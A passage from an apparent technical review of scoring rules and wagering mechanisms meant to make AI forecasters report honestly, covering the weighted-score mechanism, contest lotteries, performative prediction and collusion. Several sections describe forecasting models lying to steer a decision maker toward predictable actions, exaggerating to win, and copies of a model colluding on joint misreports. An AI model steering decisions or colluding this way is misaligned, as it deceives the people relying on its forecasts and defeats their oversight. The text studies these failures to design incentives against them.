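The competitive rule exposes every forecaster to the same risk, even though some may be more confident or have more to spend. Lambert and colleagues (2014) show how to add stakes by repairing a parimutuel pool.

In an ordinary pool, the profit on a winning bet depends on how much money others put on the same outcome, so a bettor has to guess what they will do. The first step is to multiply everyone's profit or loss by the fraction of the money that backed the winner. A bettor's profit then equals its stake times

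(1 if it was right, or 0 if it was wrong) − (the fraction of all the money that was right).

The best bet is now always the outcome that the bettor thinks likelier. But a bettor who believes 0.6 still places the same bet as one who believes 0.9. The second step is therefore to let bettors state probabilities, and to replace the 1 or 0 with a proper score between 0 and 1. This gives the weighted-score mechanism. A contestant with stake *m*ᵢ gets back

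*m*ᵢ × (1 + *s*ᵢ − *S*),

where *S* is the average of all the scores, weighted by stake. The profits add up to zero because the contestants' scores are, on average, equal to *S*.

The contestant's own score is part of *S*, but this doesn't affect its best report. Raising its score by 0.01 raises *S* by only 0.01 times its share of the pool, so the contestant still gains. Suppose A stakes 3 and B stakes 1. If the event happens, the scores are 0.99 and 0.75 and their weighted average is 0.93, so A makes 3 × 0.06 = 0.18 and B loses the same amount. If the event doesn't happen, A loses 0.42. By its own estimate, A expects to make 0.12, and any misreport would lower that amount.

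A contestant that expects to profit can expect a larger profit by staking more, so stakes can also show who is confident. But its profit can never exceed its stake, whereas a parimutuel bettor who backs a longshot can win many times the amount bet.

Stakes also remove a weakness of the competitive rule, which sometimes rewards a forecaster for entering under several names. With two rivals, a forecaster who enters twice with the same report increases its total gain or loss by a third. With ten rivals, the increase is 82%. In the weighted-score mechanism, splitting a stake between two accounts doesn't change the forecaster's total gain or loss, a property called sybilproofness. This matters for AI models because they are easy to copy.

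A second uniqueness theorem in the 2008 paper also relies on sybilproofness. Lambert and colleagues treat a contestant who stakes 3 as three contestants who each stake 1 and make the same report. Sybilproofness requires the total payout to be the same either way, and the earlier theorem determines the payouts for equal stakes. Weighted-score mechanisms are therefore the only smooth ones that have both sybilproofness and the other properties, though the scoring rule may vary with the total amount staked.

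The 2014 paper also requires a contestant's expected share to rise whenever its forecast moves closer to the true probability, whether from above or below. If the true probability is 0.7, for example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 must earn the same on average. Lambert and colleagues prove that only Brier scores, up to scaling, meet this requirement. It is sensible for some purposes, but an organiser who cares more about errors near 0 and 1 might prefer another proper score, which would still reward honesty.

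None of these theorems guarantees that profits go to the best informed. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when forecasters disagree, the weighted-score mechanism allows a risk-free profit. If A, B and a third model each stake 1, the third model can report 0.7 and make about 0.027 whether or not the event happens. To do this, it needs the other two reports but no information about the event.

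### Learning from rivals

Honesty under the competitive rule doesn't require immutable beliefs. If B thinks that A is well informed and will probably score highly, B expects to lose more, but the same report still gives B the best score.

Other schemes do require immutable beliefs, because rivals' reports affect how much a forecaster's own score counts. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this by paying forecaster B its Brier reward multiplied by forecaster A's report. If B treats A's report as a fixed number, the multiplication does not change B's best report. But suppose again that B has no data and that A's data are right 90% of the time. A's honest report then averages 0.82 when the event happens and 0.18 when it doesn't. B's score counts for much more when the event happens, so B maximizes its expected payment by reporting 0.82, although it believes the probability is 0.5.

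An extension of the weighted-score mechanism, from the 2008 paper, has the same flaw. It uses half the contestants' reports to adjust the scoring rule for the other half. Witkowski and colleagues test a version with four forecasters who each receive a signal about a fifty-fifty event. The first forecaster's signal is wrong 20% of the time, and the others' signals are wrong 30% of the time. In this set-up, the first forecaster does best to report about 0.84 when it believes 0.8.

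The ordinary weighted-score mechanism is vulnerable only through the stakes. A contestant's own score counts for less when its stake makes up more of the pool, so the size of the pool matters if it is linked to the outcome. Lambert and colleagues find that a contestant with stake *w* in a pool of *W* should report its belief plus

−Cov(*w*/*W*, *X*) / (1 − E[*w*/*W*]),

where *X* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and both terms are conditional on what the contestant knows. In their example, one player knows nothing and stakes the minimum for fun, while another knows the outcome and stakes ten times as much. A third player sometimes learns that the event won't happen, and only then joins in with a large stake. A large pool is therefore a sign that the event won't happen. The first player believes 50% but should report about 49%.

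The bias shrinks at least in proportion to the number of participants, which doesn't help in a contest between two or three models. But if the organiser fixes the stakes in advance, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. The bias returns if models can choose how much to stake after seeing their evidence, as they do in some wagering schemes for language models.

### Stakes that contestants cannot lose

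If A and B each stake 1 in the weighted-score mechanism, A can lose at most 0.28 and B at most 0.12, so most of their money is safe. Because they still disagree, both would expect to profit from a further bet. At a price of 0.70, A would buy "yes" contracts, which it values at 0.90, from B, which values them at 0.50.

An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no such trade remains. For betting, *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2019) makes this precise by requiring that, of any two contestants with different reports, at least one loses its whole stake under some outcome. The impossibility theorem that Freeman and Pennock cite comes from *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2017). Of the theorem's four properties, the weighted-score mechanism lacks only Pareto optimality.

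Freeman and colleagues also designed a compromise in which contestants buy "yes" and "no" contracts in two linked auctions. It is honest in the weak sense that contestants can't gain by misreporting, and in simulations with real contest data it left far fewer trades undone than earlier honest mechanisms. However, it makes no trades with fewer than four contestants, so it wouldn't help A and B.

The theorem covers only mechanisms without randomness, so a lottery can get around it. Chen and colleagues first calculate the weighted-score payouts, then give each contestant a chance of winning the whole pool in proportion to its payout. If A and B each stake 1 and the event happens, their payouts would be 1.12 and 0.88, so A wins the pool of 2 with probability 0.56. Expected payouts don't change, so contestants have the same incentive to be honest, and each now risks its entire stake. The drawback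 is that everyone except the winner loses that stake, even if their forecasts were excellent.

Money left unspent is a minor fault for a developer training AI models, because the developer doesn't need to attract bettors and can make the rewards as large as it likes. The models also have no side bets to make.

### When only the best score wins

Many real contests rank the contestants and reward those at the top, rather than paying relative scores. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

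In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler studied forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating a rival. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate its probabilities towards 0 or 1, so its reports can look overconfident even if its beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

A small bonus for winning can be enough to make a forecaster exaggerate. In the earlier example of two forecasters who believe 0.8 and 0.9, the first can raise its estimated chance of winning from 20% to 80% by reporting just above 0.9. This lowers its expected Brier reward by only 0.01, so it should exaggerate if the bonus is worth more than about 0.017, which is less than 2% of the maximum Brier reward.

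If only winning matters, the second forecaster has a reason to report an even higher probability. Both can end up reporting 1, with a coin toss to break the tie. Neither then gains by lowering its report, since it would win only if the event doesn't happen. The same equilibrium exists for any two forecasters who both think the event is more likely than not, so the organiser learns almost nothing about how likely they think it is.

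Adding contestants can leave an honest forecaster with no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* where an event's true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is exactly right. If she reports 0 or 1 instead, her chance of winning rises to one half.

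At least one contestant has exploited this. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the results of the "March Madness" college basketball tournament. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. His account shows that a contestant with ordinary statistical tools could find this strategy, and that he spent effort on predicting rivals that could have gone into predicting basketball. It doesn't show how common the strategy was or how much it helped him.

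Exaggerated forecasts can still be useful. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision maker who knows how the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it. Witkowski and colleagues also cite a later model in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are strategic than when they are honest. When each forecaster has only some of the evidence, averaging tends to give a probability that is too cautious, and exaggeration can offset that. An organiser can get a similar benefit more safely by collecting honest forecasts and making their average more extreme, because the organiser then controls the size of the adjustment.

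### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any probability between 0 and 1, so many different reports must lead to the same result. If forecaster B reports 0.5, for example, forecaster A wins in the same circumstances whether A reports 0.6 or 0.99.

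Their solution is to turn relative scores into chances of winning. In the event lottery, each of *n* forecasters wins the prize with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the rivals),

where the scores lie between 0 and 1. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and the competitive scoring rule moves it up or down. The chances always add up to one, and the forecaster's own score has a fixed weight, so honesty is best even if the forecasters would learn from one another.

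With the Brier score, A wins with probability 0.62 if the event happens and 0.22 if it doesn't. By A's own estimate, its overall chance of winning is 0.58. If it exaggerated its forecast to 1, that chance would fall to 0.575.

The lottery also stops risk aversion from distorting forecasts. A risk-averse forecaster that receives the competitive score in money might move its forecast towards its rival's to reduce its possible loss. When the only possible outcomes are winning a single prize or not winning it, any forecaster that wants the prize should maximise its chance of winning.

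The drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. If A's estimate of 0.9 is correct, A still wins only 58% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters and one event, no smooth, strictly honest contest that treats forecasters alike and always favours the more accurate one can choose that forecaster more often than this. They also prove that no smooth, strictly honest contest that treats forecasters alike can always favour the one with the better expected log score, because that score has no lower limit.

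More events can help, depending on how the organiser uses them. One method draws a single event at random and awards the prize by that event's lottery. This rewards honest reports even when the events are related, but none of the *n* contestants ever has more than a 2/*n* chance of winning. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time.

The other method holds a lottery for one point on each event and gives the prize to whoever collects the most points. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty also depends on independence, meaning that information about one event must not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others or about how well its rivals will do on them. Sets of forecasting questions often break this condition, for example when several questions depend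 on the same election.

Suppose A and B forecast a series of independent events that each have a true probability of 0.9, and both report honestly. The table shows how often A, the better forecaster, wins.

| Number of events | Highest total Brier score | Most points in the event lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 58% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The comparison makes awarding the prize to the highest score look better than it is, because contestants who know that rule have a reason to report dishonest probabilities. But if the models don't know the rule and nobody has trained them to win under it, the organiser can use the highest score and avoid the lottery's extra noise.

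### How many events an honest contest needs

The noise gets worse as more forecasters enter. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster competing against rivals who are always completely wrong. With 100 contestants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each rival has just under a 1% chance. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster will have two points on average, while at least one of the 99 rivals will probably have four or more by luck.

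Frongillo and colleagues prove that with *n* forecasters, the number of events the lottery needs grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*, whereas the bound in the original analysis grew with *n*² log *n*. For 100 forecasters and an allowed accuracy gap of 0.1, they estimate that the older bound requires around a million events. They compare this with the Kaggle basketball contest, which had 442 forecasters and, by their count, the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. That count includes every possible pairing of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games.

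They also propose a method that needs fewer events when there are many forecasters. It uses multiplicative weights, a standard machine-learning algorithm, and makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to

exp(*η* × total Brier score).

If *η* is very large, the highest score almost always wins, so forecasters are again tempted to exaggerate. If *η* is small, one event hardly changes anyone's chances, so a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost linearly with its score, and it does best by nearly maximising its expected score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for *η* below one quarter, any report more than 4*η* away from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. This guarantee assumes immutable beliefs, while the event lottery's does not.

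The next table uses their formulas to show how many events are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of choosing a forecaster whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best. Easier cases need far fewer events.

| Method | Honesty | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Assumed, not encouraged | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Event lottery | Exact | 30,000 | 440,000 |
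| Multiplicative weights | Within 0.01 of belief | 120,000 | 170,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does not increase the number of events needed in this setting, except by constant factors. The first and last methods do both need a number of events proportional to log *n*, but the constant factor is about a hundred, which would matter a great deal in a real contest. With only ten forecasters, the event lottery needs fewer events than the other honest method and has a stronger honesty guarantee.

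The running example shows that multiplicative weights can require many events to clearly favour the better forecaster. To keep reports within 0.01 of beliefs, *η* has to be 0.0025. After 100 events with a true probability of 0.9, A leads B by about 16 points of total Brier reward, yet its chance of winning is only about 51%. A larger *η* would reward that lead more, but would allow more exaggeration. Frongillo and colleagues also warn that contestants may waste effort modelling their rivals even when the possible gain is small. They suggest a smaller *η*, which would require still more events.

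The method is better suited to an organiser who chooses a forecaster before each event, using the scores so far. Frongillo and colleagues show that after *T* events with *n* forecasters, the organiser's expected total Brier reward is at most 2√(10*T* ln *n*) below what the best forecaster's true beliefs would have earned. With two models and 10,000 events, the gap is at most about 0.05 per event. The guarantee holds even if the models plan many events ahead to increase their chances of being chosen, as long as each avoids reports that are certain to do worse than some alternative.

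## Forecasts that influence what they predict

Solo scoring and the competitive rule both make honesty the best strategy only if the forecast can't affect the event. Many forecasts do affect the events they predict. Drivers avoid a road after hearing that it will be congested, and governments impose lockdowns after forecasts of rising infections. This is called performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality.

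A forecaster who knows every probability exactly can then earn the best score by causing harm. Suppose a bank has a 0.4 chance of failing if the published forecast is below 0.5, but a higher forecast frightens depositors and raises the chance to 0.95. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.95 would both turn out to be correct. The expected Brier reward is 0.76 for the first and about 0.95 for the second, so the forecaster does best to publish 0.95 and start the run. Over many such banks, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. (This is an original calculation, as are the other worked figures in this section that have no named source.)

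A forecaster who can influence an event can gain by making it more predictable, because proper scores are higher, on average, for events that are easier to predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast has only a limited influence, they can design a scoring rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

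Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% leads to extra care and is far too high, while any forecast of 70% or less leads to no extra care and is too low. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, because it is the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

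### Steering towards the predictable action

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct set of forecasts always exists if a forecast affects the event only through the action someone takes, because the probability of the event given that action then doesn't depend on the forecast. Here, the correct forecasts are 90% without care and 20% with it.

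But the hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the extra care and the forecaster's expected Brier reward is 0.84. If the forecaster claims that more than 90% of these patients would die even with the extra care, the hospital withholds it and the expected reward is 0.91. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient of this type receives the extra care.

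Othman and Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a decision maker chooses between two actions, here called X and Y. X succeeds with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes whichever action has the better forecast and pays the forecaster a log score. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes X, and the forecaster expects

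0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

If the forecaster reports 0.2 for X and 0.25 for Y, the decision maker takes Y, and the forecaster expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The lie raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.13 and halves the decision maker's chance of success. The Brier score also rewards the lie, with an expected reward of 0.75 for X and about 0.81 for Y. Multiplying the scores by ten, which strengthens the incentive for honesty in ordinary forecasting, would strengthen the incentive to lie here.

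The two parties' interests sometimes align. If X succeeded 90% of the time and Y 50% of the time, the forecaster would also prefer X. With two possible outcomes, their interests conflict when the better action's probability of success is closer to one half than the worse action's.

Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast will both choose the truly best action and get an honest forecast for it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision maker wants.

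Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that allows the decision to depend on the forecasts in any way. If some events are easier to predict than others, an ordinary proper score can reward a false forecast even for the action the decision maker takes. Boeken (2026) gives an example in a talk, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. Honest forecasts of 0.5 for action X and 0.25 for action Y lead the decision maker to choose X, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Forecasts of 0.4 for both lead the decision maker to choose Y, and the expected penalty falls to 0.21, although the true probability for Y is 0.25.

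### Remedies with one forecaster

Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get around the impossibility by choosing at random, giving every action some chance and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. When the less likely action is taken, the score for its forecast is multiplied by ten, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action looks better. But the decision maker has to take the worse action one time in ten. Hudson objects that people can't credibly commit to actions they consider terrible, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

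Another option is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a forecaster who steers the decision maker to Y expects a reward of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score to this reward, so that the forecaster also has to state the right probability for the chosen action. The score must be smaller than the gap in value between any two actions. This method requires someone to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson notes is a notoriously hard part of aligning AI systems with human wishes. It can also fail if an outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report them.

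Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the advantage of easy events from the score. If the organiser can test the same forecasts on several outcomes, it can estimate how far each forecast is from the true probability and ignore the uncertainty that no forecaster could avoid. For a forecast *f* and an observed frequency *p̂* among *m* outcomes of the same action, the estimated Brier error is

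(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*m* − 1).

On average, this penalty equals the forecast's squared error, so honest forecasts for X and Y both have an expected penalty of zero. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken. It also leaves the forecaster free to lie about actions that the decision maker doesn't take. For example, a forecaster who reports 0.2 for X and 0.25 for Y still has an expected penalty of zero, and the decision maker still chooses the wrong action.

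### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward them with the competitive scoring rule, applied to their forecasts for whichever action the decision maker takes. With a rival forecasting the same event, the organiser can measure how hard the event is to predict without repeated outcomes. If both forecasters report 0.25 for Y, they both benefit from how predictable Y is, and the benefit cancels out. The effect of making Y less predictable would also cancel out.

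Indifference alone doesn't stop forecasters from telling the same lie. Hudson prevents this with the optimistic decision rule, under which the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. The table shows what happens in Othman and Sandholm's example if both forecasters know the true probabilities but make the same false report, and one then switches to an honest one. Payments are based on Brier scores.

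| Both report | Action taken | If one switches to honesty | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 0.2, Y 0.25 | Y | The decision maker takes X | 0.09 |
| X 0.5, Y 0.6 | Y | The decision maker still takes Y | 0.12 |
| X 0.6, Y 0.25 | X | The decision maker still takes X | 0.01 |

The general proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster can't expect to lose, because no rival's forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, whatever action the decision maker takes. Every forecaster has the option of reporting honestly, and the payments always add up to zero, so in equilibrium each forecaster expects exactly zero. By the definition of equilibrium, none can expect more by changing its report.

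If a forecaster makes an action look better than the best action really is, the decision maker takes an action that at least one forecaster has oversold. Another forecaster can report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the optimistic rule ignores the less favourable forecast. The truthful forecaster then expects a positive payment at the overseller's expense, so such overselling can't happen in equilibrium.

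If nobody oversells an action in this way but someone undersells the best one, another forecaster can report the best action honestly. That report is enough to get the action chosen, and the honest forecaster again expects to profit from its rival's error. So in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasters report its true probabilities.

The optimistic rule can be hard to follow, because few people would ignore an adviser who reports a 10% chance of success when another reports 90%. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a mild condition, which anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies. If one forecaster understates how good the best action is, the other can raise the average enough to get it chosen.

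In a larger group, one forecaster may not have enough influence on the average to change the decision. Suppose ten forecasters all report 0 for X and 0.25 for Y. If one instead reports 1 for X and 0 for Y, the averages are 0.1 and 0.225, so the decision maker still takes Y. The false reports about X are then an equilibrium. Allowing the forecasters to coordinate would break it, since nine of them could get X chosen and profit at the expense of the tenth. The decision maker can also break it by picking one forecaster at random and following its advice, because a lone honest forecaster then has some chance of getting X chosen.

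Hudson also proves that zero-sum scoring is the only kind of symmetric rule that achieves this result whatever the decision maker's preferences. The payment must follow the competitive rule, apart from an optional term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Lambert and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula without considering forecasts that influence outcomes. Hudson infers that AI systems are unlikely to acquire this incentive for honesty by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

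### Forecasts for actions not taken

Under the theorem, forecasters have no reason to lie about actions the decision maker rejects, but they have only a weak reason to be accurate about them. If one forecaster's report on an action that would otherwise be rejected is inaccurate enough, its rival can make the action look attractive, get it chosen and gain from the error.

How much this threat restrains the forecasters depends on the scoring rule. In the example, both report 0.5 for X, so a rival has to report slightly more than 0.5 for Y to get it chosen. Y's true probability is 0.25, so the rival would lose about 0.06 under the Brier score. A forecaster who reports 0 for Y is no further from the truth and would lose no more than the rival. Under the Brier score, forecasters can therefore report anything between 0 and 0.5 for Y without giving a rival a chance to gain. Under the log score,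 a report below about 0.08 would give a rival that chance, and a report of 0 would risk an infinite loss.

Forecasts for rejected actions matter to a developer who wants to train a system on the predicted results of many possible actions but can only try one. Hudson describes a rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action. Whenever the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision maker takes one they disagree about. The rule is very fragile, because even slight noise in the reports could lead the decision maker to take a terrible action.

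A safer method is to choose at random among the actions that the decision maker finds acceptable. Under mild conditions, forecasts are then honest for every action that has any chance of being chosen, however small. With a single forecaster, the decision maker would have to give every action a chance, including catastrophic ones, but with two or more, the decision maker can rule those out.

The forecasts also have to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks how much they would enjoy each of several restaurants without specifying the dishes, the forecast can still influence what they order. More detail means more actions to compare, but the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half leads to the better result, so a thousand actions would need only about ten comparisons.

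### Training small networks not to steer

Hudson tested the mechanism in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random parameters determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts, but sometimes chose others.

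Hudson trained the forecasting models with the log score. Training normally adjusts a model to make its forecasts more accurate, but Hudson also let the adjustments account for how each forecast changed the decision. This put the models under direct pressure to steer the decision, so the experiment is a demanding test of whether competition can remove that pressure.

One group of models trained without a rival. Another trained against a detached copy, whose forecasts the training process treated as fixed. A third scored two forecasts from the same model against each other, using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to make the forecasts slightly different.

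The models trained without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility (how much the user valued the results) stopped improving. With either form of competition, both kept rising, and the differences from training without a rival were statistically significant. An organiser who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have preferred the models that steered the user.

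Hudson explains that steering reinforces itself. If a model's forecast for an action is poor, the model gains by preventing the user from choosing that action. It then has fewer chances to learn what the action would do.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as removing the forecast's influence from the training calculation. This is expected from the algebra, because identical forecasts always earn a net score of zero. Changing the decision can't improve that score, so only the ordinary incentive for accuracy remains. The result therefore mainly confirms that the formula works as intended.

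The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than removing the influence, and it produced higher utility for the user, but its advantage over the identical copy wasn't statistically significant. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggested that the dropout models led the user to try a wider range of actions. The published version instead suggests that the more accurate of two differing forecasts gains when the user chooses the action, which helps correct neglected forecasts. The experiments don't establish which explanation is right.

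The main results changed little when Hudson used the average forecast instead of the optimistic one, the Brier score instead of the log score, or more than two forecasts. But all of these tests used the same small simulated world, and none involved a language model. Developers wouldn't normally build the effect of a forecast on decisions into the training calculation, but Hudson argues that a model could still learn to steer events through its forecasts, for instance if it searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if developers keep whichever models score best after their forecasts have influenced events.

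### Forecasters who know different things

The main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If forecasters disagree, the competitive rule still rewards honesty, but only when their forecasts don't influence what they predict. A forecaster's expected reward is the squared difference between its belief and its rival's report, so a forecaster with influence has an incentive to steer the decision maker toward the action on which it believes its rival is most wrong.

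Suppose a decision maker wants an event to happen and can take action X or action Y. As in the running example, model A believes the event has a probability of 0.9 if the decision maker takes X, and model B believes 0.5. Both believe the probability is 0.95 if the decision maker takes Y, so they agree that Y is better. If both report honestly, the decision maker takes Y and each model's expected payment is zero.

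Under the optimistic rule, Model A can do better by reporting 0.96 for X, which leads the decision maker to take X. Exaggerating lowers A's expected score by less than 0.004, but A's expected gain from B's error is 0.16. Under the averaging rule, A can report its true belief about X and only 0.4 for Y. The averages are then 0.70 for X and 0.675 for Y, so the decision maker takes X and nobody checks A's false report about Y.

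Under solo Brier scoring, A would have no reason to do this, because its expected reward is about 0.95 if the decision maker takes Y and at most 0.91 if the decision maker takes X. The contest therefore creates the incentive to steer the decision. In other cases, the contest fails to remove an incentive that solo scoring already creates. For example, a rival that reports 0.5 for everything always receives a Brier reward of 0.75, so subtracting its score doesn't change the better-informed model's preference for predictable actions.

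Hudson acknowledges the problem and suggests using two versions of the same model, which would have access to the same information. Copies of one model might collude rather than compete, but that is a separate question. The dropout experiment is some evidence that small differences between forecasts don't bring steering back. But dropout only adds noise to what a single model has learned, so the experiment is a weak test of what would happen if one model had evidence that the other lacked. In a report on the project, Hudson says a theoretical solution for private information is unlikely to exist without further unrealistic assumptions.

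Later work has extended the idea without removing this assumption. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, use competition to find out which outcomes a decision maker needs to hear about. In their example, a company chooses between its old software and a new version. It values four possible results at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. With full information, the old software has the higher expected value, at 7.6 against 7.45. If an adviser combines the two good results into one category, the company still chooses the old software. But if the adviser also combines the two kinds of failure, and the company treats the two as equally likely, the new version looks better, at 7.75 against 7.4.

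Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can generally make a single adviser provide the simplest set of categories that includes everything relevant. They instead reward one adviser for simplicity and let a second split the first's categories further. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second adviser gains and the first loses, which gives the first a reason to leave out only what doesn't matter. Both advisers again have the same beliefs about the outcomes.

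This work includes an experiment in which language models selected small sets of tests that allowed a weaker model to judge which of two pieces of code was better. The models were choosing evidence about code that already existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether competition would stop a language model from steering people with its forecasts.

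## Collusion between contestants

Scoring two versions of one model against each other, as Hudson suggests, works only if the two compete. The honesty results so far concern a forecaster who decides alone, and a formula can make honesty best for every individual while paying a group to lie. Collusive arbitrage is a joint misreport that pays a group more than honesty would, whatever the outcome. (The formal definition also counts cases where the group breaks even under one outcome and gains under another.)

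Suppose two forecasters each receive a Brier reward. One believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and the other believes 0.8. If both report 0.7 instead, their total reward rises by 0.02 whether or not the event happens.

| Reports | Total if the event happens | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.80 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |

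Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, credit this observation to French, who showed in 1985 that a group with any disagreement gains by reporting its average belief. Under the Brier score, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average. Models A and B, at 0.9 and 0.5, would gain 0.08 by both reporting 0.7. They don't have to hit the average exactly, since any shared report between about 0.64 and 0.73 beats honesty under both outcomes. (These are original calculations, as are the other worked figures in this section that have no named source.)

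The forecasters at 0.6 and 0.8 each expect to lose 0.01 by reporting 0.7, so they need a side deal. If the event happens, the first can pay the second 0.06, and if it doesn't, the second can pay the first 0.14. Either way, each ends up 0.01 better off than if both had reported honestly. A developer who enters two models and collects both rewards needs no side payments, and neither do models trained on their combined reward.

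An organiser who wants only the plain average of the two forecasts still gets 0.7. But as Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), points out, the organiser can no longer see their disagreement, give more weight to the forecaster it trusts, or track each forecaster's accuracy. The false agreement may also make the organiser too confident in the average.

### Why proper scores allow it

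Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that strictly proper scoring rules allow collusive arbitrage whenever the members of a group disagree. For example, two forecasters who would report 0.6 and 0.8 under the Brier score can raise their total score, whatever happens, by both reporting 0.7. A report of 0.6 scores 0.2 better if the event happens than if it doesn't. The difference is 0.4 for a report of 0.7 and 0.6 for a report of 0.8. Because 0.4 is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, switching to 0.7 changes the forecasters' total by the same amount under either outcome. That change must be a gain, because someone who believed 0.7 would expect a better score from reporting 0.7 than from reporting 0.6 or 0.8.

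The argument works for any smooth strictly proper scoring rule, although the best shared report depends on the rule. Under the log score, A and B should both report 0.75, which raises their combined score by 0.22 whether or not the event happens.

Chun and Shachter found the same weakness in competitive scoring rules, which pay each contestant its own score minus its rivals' average. If a third, honest contestant joins the forecasters at 0.6 and 0.8, the pair still gains 0.01 by both reporting 0.7, and the third contestant loses 0.01. In general, a group of *c* colluders among *n* contestants keeps a fraction (*n* − *c*)/(*n* − 1) of what it would have gained under solo scoring. A pair keeps nothing in a contest of two, half in a contest of three, and eight ninths in a contest of ten, so the rule removes a pair's incentive to collude in this way only when there are no other contestants.

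The colluders don't have to know each other. An intermediary such as a web portal could collect their forecasts, submit the joint report and keep a guaranteed profit. In a Stanford thesis with the same title as the paper, Chun (2011) shows that honesty within the coalition is an equilibrium under some simple assumptions, including a Brier-type score. The intermediary could then learn what each forecaster believes while the organiser doesn't.

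### Rules that block riskless collusion

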